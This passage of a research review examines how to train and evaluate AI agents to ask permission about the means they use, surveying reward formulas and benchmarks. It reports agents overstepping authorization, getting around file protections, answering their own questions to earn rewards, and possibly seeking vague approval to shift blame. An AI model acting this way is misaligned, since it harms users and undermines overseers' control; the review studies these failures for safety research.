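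Relabelling the request as ambiguous wouldn't fix this, because the bonus goes to any attempt that contains at least one question, whatever it is about. An agent could ask about the file format, then open payroll, and still get the bonus.

An earlier method has the same difficulty and suggests a way out. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, have a model draft several candidate solutions and several questions, then choose the question whose possible answers divide the candidates most evenly. The value of a question *q* is

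*U*(*q*) = *EIG*(*q*) − *c*(*q*)

where *EIG* is the information gain the model expects and *c* is the cost of getting an answer. If every candidate is the same finished report, a question about payroll divides nothing and is worth −*c*. But if the candidates are plans for doing the work, some of which use payroll and some the export, the same question does divide them. The mathematics can therefore handle permissible means, provided researchers count the method as part of the solution.

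Deng and colleagues' reward could be adapted in a similar way, by adding "without opening payroll" to the statement of the manager's goal. A reply that revealed the ban would then make the statement more likely, so the agent would be rewarded for asking. The reward might be small, because the formula averages over the whole statement and the ban is only a few words of it. The agent would also receive the reward even if it then opened payroll anyway.

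### The nearest existing work

Some developers already train agents to ask for approval. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (vivo AI Lab, 2026) describes a phone agent with one action for clarifying unclear instructions and another for asking the user to accept consequences such as a payment or a deletion. Fine-tuning teaches the agent when to use each. This covers recognisably risky types of action, which are the easiest to learn, but not actions such as opening a database to read it. The report's main results are scores for whole tasks, so they don't show how well the agent learned to ask for approval.

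Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, come closest to training about means in general. They wrote 1,500 training tasks for a 4-billion-parameter model and specified how much authority each one needs on six scales, including changes to data, access to secrets and breadth of effect. Software inspects each action before and after it runs and records any excess. The main terms of the reward are

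*R* = 0.60*S* + 0.20*E* − 0.20*P* + 0.10*H* − 0.75*B* − …

*S* is success at the task, *E* is whether the agent gathered enough evidence, *P* is excess authority, *H* is a correct decision to hand the matter to a human, and *B* is the severity of any action the software blocked. Smaller penalties apply to wasted steps, malformed actions and forbidden reads.

In the best of three training runs, the share of attempts at 500 new tasks that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. The other two training runs reached about 86% on a smaller test. The improvement didn't carry over well to unfamiliar tasks. On an outside benchmark that offers a choice between ordinary and more powerful tools, the model used too much power in 45.0% of cases after training, compared with 45.2% before. Further training on tasks of that kind reduced this to 38.1%.

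Tu and Tu reward the model for turning to a human at the right moment, but they don't report how often it did so. Their results show that training can teach restraint, but not whether it taught the model to ask.

Their standard also differs from permission, because it measures what the task needs, and a manager can forbid something the task needs or allow more than it needs. The same applies to *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which trained a model to give narrower access to the helper agents it assigns work to. In one example, the untrained model gave an image-analysis helper a whole folder and three tools, while the trained one gave it three files and permission to read them. The trained model completed all five rounds of that task and the untrained one completed four, so narrow access needn't hinder the work. An agent with this training might not open payroll when the export is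 available. But when only payroll has the figures, the task needs it, and nothing in the training would prompt the agent to check with the manager.

The weights in Tu and Tu's reward also mean that an agent can score higher by overstepping a limit than by respecting it. If *P* is 1 and no other penalty applies, an agent that finishes by overstepping scores 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.60. One that gathers the evidence and then stops short of the limit scores 0.20. The penalty discourages overstepping but doesn't rule it out, so respecting the limit is only one aim among several. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a different reward for assistants that act on their own initiative. It subtracts a penalty for each interruption and question, but argues that authorization can't be only a soft penalty, because a large enough benefit would offset it.

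### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This guidance is broad enough to include permission, since an agent that opens payroll is assuming the manager wouldn't mind. In the same passage, OpenAI recommends controlling side effects and staying within bounds to limit the harm from mistakes.

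OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes following social and professional norms.

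These values can conflict when a request doesn't mention payroll. Faithfulness to the manager's intent favors finishing the report, while professional norms favor leaving salary data alone. Asking would satisfy both, though it would cause an interruption. Worked examples could show a model how to weigh such cases, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

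A specification also has to be turned into scores or examples before it affects training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec includes commitments about what the company intends in training. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so we can't infer from the Spec how often those models ask about permission.

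### A possible reward for questions about means

The design proposed below scores the agent's complete action log as well as the report. Nobody seems to have tested the design as a whole.

Suppose payroll is now the only source for the commissions. A complete report scores 1, and a report that leaves the commissions blank and says so scores 0.6. Each question lowers the score by 0.05. If the agent breaks any of the manager's limits, the run scores −1, however good the report is. Training uses pairs of tasks with the same request and files. The simulated manager would allow the agent to use payroll in one task and forbid it in the other.

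| What the agent does | Manager would allow it | Manager would forbid it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens payroll without asking | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Leaves the commissions blank | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks first and obeys the answer | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Asking scores best on average, but the score depends on when the agent asks. An agent that opens payroll before asking about it has already failed the run in half of the cases. The simulated manager has to answer from a written list of her limits, because asking would be useless if she deflected unexpected questions.

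The agent also needs practice at not asking. In some tasks, the request would explicitly allow the agent to open payroll, so opening it would score 1 and asking first 0.95. In others, the approved export would be available, and using it without asking would also score 1, which gives the agent credit for finding a safe route on its own. A third group would involve ordinary material that the manager always allows, such as last month's sales figures. Without these tasks, the agent could learn to ask about every file the request doesn't mention.

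The mix of tasks matters as much as the scores. If the manager forbids payroll in a share *p* of the tasks, and a breach scores −*k*, asking beats opening payroll without asking when

*p* × (0.6 + *k*) > 0.05

With *k* = 1, the agent will do better by taking the risk unless the manager forbids it in more than about 3% of tasks. Raising *k* to 10 lowers the threshold to about 0.5%. This turns the earlier comparison into a training signal. Because the penalty is still finite, the most sensitive systems would also need a technical block.

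Agents in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* overstepped their authorization in 19.2% of delegated tasks, at similar rates whether or not doing so caused direct harm. A reward that penalised only harmful outcomes would therefore leave many breaches unpenalised. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) found that all ten models tested stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Training a model to judge written examples correctly might do little to change how it acts, so training should use real runs with tools.

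It also isn't obvious who should decide when asking is right. CIGAsk relies on labels that come with its datasets, and it is easy to check whether a table has figures for two years. Whether an agent needs permission is more a matter of opinion. Pochampally had three people label 156 scenarios as calling for action, a request for permission, a request for information or a refusal, and all three agreed on only 79. In 8 of the 12 scenarios where the proposed action went beyond what the user had asked for, most annotators still chose action. Training on majority labels would teach the agent what a typical annotator prefers. Giving each simulated manager a different written list of limits would at least teach it that managers differ.

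### Asking too much, for show, or for cover

Any reward for asking questions can make a model ask too many. The full CIGAsk reward penalises asking about clear queries, yet the trained model still asked about 26.0% of them. Because clear queries were about five times as common as ambiguous ones, roughly three in five of its questions must have been about clear queries. When Li and colleagues raised the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5, the model asked about fewer clear queries but also fewer ambiguous ones, and accuracy fell to 0.703. Starting from a different model, Gemma-2-9B, worked far better, with questions about 81.3% of ambiguous queries and 3.1% of clear ones. Asking for permission too often would also add to approval fatigue.

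A model can also learn to produce something that only looks like a question. Li and colleagues found that some of their models wrote a question and then a plausible answer, without waiting for the user, or just restated the query. Removing the ambiguity bonus roughly doubled the rate of such failures. An agent that answered its own request for permission would be approving its own action. The harness can prevent this by accepting approval only from the requester's messages.

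Rewarding questions for their apparent quality is risky too. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues replaced the information-gain reward with a language model's rating of each question. The agent's success on airline tasks fell to 8.0%, compared with 14.3% without any questions. The researchers also had to make their simulated user reveal details only in reply to specific and relevant questions. With a user who shared details more freely, the clarifier tended to earn its reward with generic questions.

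An agent might also learn to ask in order to shift blame, though this risk is more speculative and no experiment seems to have looked for it. It would arise if the reward excused any breach that followed a "yes". Suppose the simulated manager approves whatever the agent proposes, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. An agent that asks "May I use whatever data I need?" and then opens payroll would score 0.95 every time, more than the 0.75 for asking properly and obeying the answer. Training would then favour asking inattentive people vague questions, and the manager would be held responsible for approvals she had barely considered.

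One remedy is to let approval excuse an action only if the agent's question named the system and what the agent would do with it, as in "May I read the commission figures in the payroll database?" Short, single questions may also work better. When Pochampally's models asked a simple permission question, a plain "yes" settled the matter 97.5% of the time, but it was much less reliable when the question also requested information. Some of the simulated managers should also refuse, answer carelessly or fail to reply, so that the agent learns to take the safe route when it has no clear permission.

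## How should asking about means be evaluated?

Existing tests can show when an agent oversteps its authority, and some score whether it asks useful questions. None compares questions about the target with questions about permissible means under equal conditions. AM-Bench comes close, but nobody answered the agents' questions, and missing goals were much easier to notice than missing limits. A fair comparison needs a missing goal and a missing limit that are equally serious and equally easy to notice, and a simulated user who can answer questions about both. Nobody seems to have run such a test, although most of its parts already exist.

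### Writing down what the user authorised

Before researchers can say that an agent overstepped, they have to record what the user allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark that does this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has an explicit list of the changes the user authorised. There is also a very short list of implicit permissions, under which the agent may mark an email as read if it also deals with that email, for example by replying. A program extracts every successful change from the agent's log and counts any change on neither list as a violation.

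In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply and then commented on a linked internal ticket that the user hadn't mentioned. These models would have passed an evaluation that checked only for the reply.

The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. According to the abstract, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal also contained a violation, but this figure is inflated by 45 tasks with ambiguous requests. In these tasks, two emails might fit the user's description, for example, and the agent should ask before changing anything. There is no final goal to check, so the program automatically marks the goal as achieved. These tasks account for 192 of the 252 runs that were marked as achieving the goal but contained a violation. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained a violation.

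On the ambiguous tasks, models changed something before asking in 38.8% of runs, despite instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous. But in the printed examples of these tasks, the ambiguity is mostly about the target, such as which email to forward. In the tasks about overreach, the agent should do only what the user requested. If it asked "May I also update the ticket?" before sending the reply, the scoring program would probably count the question as needless. The program also ignores anything the agent only reads, so it wouldn't detect the agent opening the payroll database.

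The benchmark in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* can cover more kinds of action because a language model judges the agent's whole log. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases of agents going too far. Each task has an "authorization contract" that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing, and the specific actions that would exceed the instruction. In one task, the user wants the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but posting on the forum from the user's account is outside the contract.

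The rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the simulated user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the runs in which they didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area, but it doesn't show that asking prevented overstepping. Something else about a run could make an agent both ask and avoid overstepping. The researchers also counted a question on any subject as consultation, even one about a date format.

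The contract's forbidden actions are always forbidden, and the agent can always finish without them. An agent could therefore get a perfect score by strictly following the instruction, without asking anything. This is a good test of restraint, but it can't show whether an agent asks when it needs a permission that the user might well give.

Some tests compare the state of a project before and after the agent's work. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) does this with about 7,400 small coding tasks and eleven measures, including unrequested files and unnecessary changes to the computer's setup. When Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to run or test existing functions, it failed the stated task in only 0.5% of runs, but it left unrequested files in 79.0% and changed the setup unnecessarily in 28.0%. Almost none of these side effects would have affected a score based only on task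 completion.

Many of those files may be leftover test scripts that few developers would mind. The 0.5% is also uncertain, because the language model that judged whether agents had done the task agreed with human reviewers in only 72.0% of cases. One measure combines reading too few files with reading too many. Its high rates (up to 98.5%) seem to come mainly from agents that skipped files they needed, so these rates are not evidence of unauthorised access.

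### Scoring missed and needless questions

An agent could avoid most violations by asking about everything. In SABench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest violation rate, at 5.5%, but also asked needless questions most often, in 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks. An evaluation therefore has to penalise both violations and needless questions.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, do this with a single score. They took 300 coding and database tasks and introduced three to five gaps or contradictions into each. One request, for example, is to count "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". The agent can put questions to a simulated human, who answers if the question concerns one of these gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The score combines two fractions:

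precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

The models, all from early 2026, did poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Ask-F1, 57.5% on the database tasks. It solved 90.7% of those tasks when it had all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. Many of the gaps became apparent only during the work. Opus resolved 61% of them when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A test of permission questions should therefore also let agents ask partway through a task.

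HiL-Bench doesn't test whether agents ask about permission, because every gap in its tasks has to prevent the agent from completing the task correctly. If an agent asked whether it was allowed to open a table, the simulated human would presumably call the question irrelevant, and the agent's precision would fall. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model became better at asking, even on the type of task it hadn't trained on. But the same reward would discourage questions about permission unless researchers added gaps about permission to the tasks.

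A benchmark that tests whether agents ask about permissible means should calculate Ask-F1 separately for means and for the target, since a combined score could hide an agent that asks only about the target. Recall would still be misleading for means. For example, if an agent used an approved export instead of accessing payroll, its recall would fall because it never resolved whether it was allowed to access payroll, even though it did nothing wrong.

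### Testing agents in real sessions

Agents may also behave more carefully if they recognise that a task is artificial. The continuation audits that Lim and Neo published in November 2026 reduce this problem by starting from real coding sessions, each cut off partway through. The model under test continues as the agent, while a language model called the auditor plays the user, writes the tool results and steers the session towards a situation in which the agent could overstep. Judges score only what happens after the cut. Lim and Neo ran 900 audits, one for each combination of 100 sessions, three situations and three models.

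To check realism, a judge compared 90 of the continuations with other real sessions and picked the more realistic of each pair. It picked the continuation 42% of the time, and when it compared the original sessions with the same set, it picked the original 43% of the time. Audits an auditor invented from scratch won only 29% of their comparisons. The 90 continuations came from just ten original sessions, so the result needs a larger check. None of the 900 audits contained an outright statement by the model that it was being tested, though five contained some sign of suspicion.

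Each model overstepped most often in a different situation:

| Situation | Range across the three models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Using a colleague's access | 1–6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Getting around a file protection | 87–94% | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Changing files when the user had only asked questions | 6–31% | Kimi K3 |

Only Kimi K3 has a large lead, with about twice the next model's rate. The situation mattered much more than the model, so an average across situations would be a poor description of any of these agents.

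The file protection had no explanation, so an agent could have taken it for a fault. When Lim and Neo repeated those audits with a written rule against changing protected files, only Kimi K3 still got around the protection, in 13 of 100 audits. Most of the original breaches therefore seem to reflect how the models interpreted unexplained protection, but in those 13 audits Kimi K3 broke a rule it had been given.

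The judges recorded whether an agent overstepped, but not whether it asked first. Some agents never had the chance to overstep, because the auditor didn't lead them to the colleague's access details. A test of asking should count only the runs in which the agent reached the point where it had to decide.

### A matched test

The closest existing design is AppWorld-UL, which Chen and colleagues built by modifying complete tasks so that the agent had to consult the user. The design proposed below adapts their method to permissions that the user never mentioned. No published study seems to have tried this design.

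Suppose the manager wants a sales report that includes commissions. One version of the request leaves out the quarter, and another leaves out whether the agent may use payroll.

| | Target gap | Permission gap |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Which quarter the report covers | Whether the agent may use payroll |
| What happens if the agent carries on | The template fills in the current quarter | The payroll database opens |
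| Cue in the sales folder | "Some reports this month cover last quarter" | "Some reports need approval to use payroll" |
| Manager's answer | This quarter in half the runs, last quarter in the other half | Yes in half the runs, no in the other half |
| Safe route | Report both quarters, clearly labelled | Add up the commission statements in the sales folder |

Neither gap stops the work, and both cues raise a doubt without settling it. The two safe routes should take about the same amount of extra work. Before the test, researchers would ask experienced managers how serious each mistake would be and keep only pairs with similar ratings. They would also show the materials to office workers and adjust the cues until they noticed both gaps equally often. If agents then noticed the permission gap less often than the target gap, the difference would reflect the agents rather than how the researchers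 wrote the tasks.

Complete requests would serve as controls. *SNARE* (2026), a method for generating tests of overreach, runs each type of scenario with the user's consent unstated, granted and refused. The same three versions would be useful here. An agent that opens payroll after a clear refusal is disobeying, and one that asks after the manager has already agreed is asking needlessly. The controls would also show how well the agent performs when no information is missing. In AppWorld-UL, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 41.8% to 78.1% when Chen and colleagues gave it the hidden information, so it still failed more than a fifth of the tasks.

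Two people who can't see which version the agent received would sort its questions into three groups:

- Target: "Which quarter do you want?"
- Preference: "Would you rather have formulas or a script?"
- Permission: "May I open the payroll database?"

A question such as "Should I take the commissions from payroll or from the statements?" could be about which source the user prefers or about whether the agent is allowed to use payroll. The coders should mark it as unclear, and the researchers should report the results with and without the unclear questions. A permission question would count only if the agent asked it before opening payroll, and a question about the quarter would count only if the agent asked it before delivering the report.

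The difference in asking would then be

(*T*₁ − *T*₀) − (*M*₁ − *M*₀)

where *T*₁ is the share of runs with a target question when the quarter is missing, and *T*₀ is the share when the request is complete. *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the same shares for permission questions. If agents asked about the quarter in 40% of runs when it was missing and 5% when it wasn't, and about payroll in 15% and 3%, the difference would be 35 − 12 = 23 percentage points.

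### Scoring the four outcomes

The ask rate is only part of the result, because an agent can handle a gap well without asking. Each run with a gap would have one of four main outcomes:

| Outcome | Quarter missing | Payroll permission missing |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | Asks which quarter and follows the answer | Asks before opening payroll and follows the answer |
| Took a safe route | Reports both quarters | Adds up the commission statements |
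| Guessed rightly | Picks the quarter the manager wanted | Opens payroll, and the manager would have agreed |
| Guessed wrongly or overstepped | Picks the other quarter | Opens payroll, and the manager would have refused |

If the report is otherwise correct, the first three outcomes pass on both completion and compliance. Picking the wrong quarter fails on completion, while opening payroll against the manager's wishes fails on compliance. An agent that asks and then ignores a refusal has overstepped. Runs that end with neither a report nor a question need their own category. UnderSpecBench does this, separating refusals, postponed work and empty replies.

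An agent sees the same files whether or not the manager would agree, so guessing rightly and overstepping are the same decision. Researchers should therefore add their rates together when comparing agents. Suppose two agents each ask about payroll in 15% of runs, but one takes the safe route in 75% and guesses in 10%, while the other guesses in 85%. If half the managers would refuse, the first oversteps in 5% of runs and the second in 42.5%.

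The simulated manager has to reply to the agent's questions, or the evaluation will overstate how much asking reduces task success. When agents in SABench were instructed to confirm certain changes before making them, violations fell by 52–71% in three models, but success also fell by 13–17 points. Nobody answered the agents, so some of the lost success probably came from tasks they would have finished after a "yes".

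The test would also need many different tasks, because repeating the sales report wouldn't show whether the result applied to other work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* treats its 47 task templates as the independent units, since tasks from the same template have a similar structure. It found a violation rate 30.3 points higher for ambiguous tasks than for the others, but the 95% interval was wide, from 9.7 to 53.1 points.

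### Who decides what an unstated limit was?

Reasonable people often disagree about whether a change was permitted. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three people judged 106 possible changes without seeing the program's verdicts. For 28 of them, there was no majority for either "authorised" or "not authorised". The majority agreed with the program on 72 of the other 78, and in all six disagreements the people were more lenient. The violation rate also depends heavily on which unauthorised changes are counted. Counting only those that outsiders could see would have halved the rate from 15.2% to 7.6%, although the models would have ranked in a similar order.

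Evaluators can still disagree about whether an agent overstepped, even when they can see exactly what it did. In one task from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, the user wanted the AI agent to send show dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket type. A human reviewer thought this went too far, but the language model judging the run classified the extra details as useful context. Lim and Neo found a similar disagreement over whether an agent that edits only comments or documentation while answering a question has changed the user's files. Under their written rule it had, but the human reviewer had been ignoring such edits.

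Researchers can run the matched test without choosing one correct limit. They would first ask a panel whether they would allow each action in that situation, then give the simulated managers the same spread of answers. If 40% of the panel would refuse access to payroll, 40% of the managers would refuse, instead of the even split above. Researchers would score each run against that manager's own list. Cases that divide the panel are the most useful for measuring questions. One weakness is that people may set stricter limits in a survey than they would in their own work.

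A cue that comes too close to stating the limit can remove the behaviour under test. Qu and colleagues found that agents overstepped far less often when the request included an explicit statement of consent. Researchers could use several strengths of cue for both gaps and report how often agents ask at each strength. The tool for contacting the manager should also have a neutral name, such as "message the manager", because "request permission" would itself be a hint.

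Simulated managers can also make asking look too easy. Shim, Song and colleagues, in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, argue that existing simulated users are too cooperative, and built one that can be impatient, go off topic or give incomplete messages. *Drift-Bench* (2026) found that the benefit of clarification varies with the user's persona and the kind of fault in the request. Some managers in the matched test should therefore answer slowly or vaguely, and do so equally often for both gaps, so that agents don't have more reason to ask about the quarter than about payroll.
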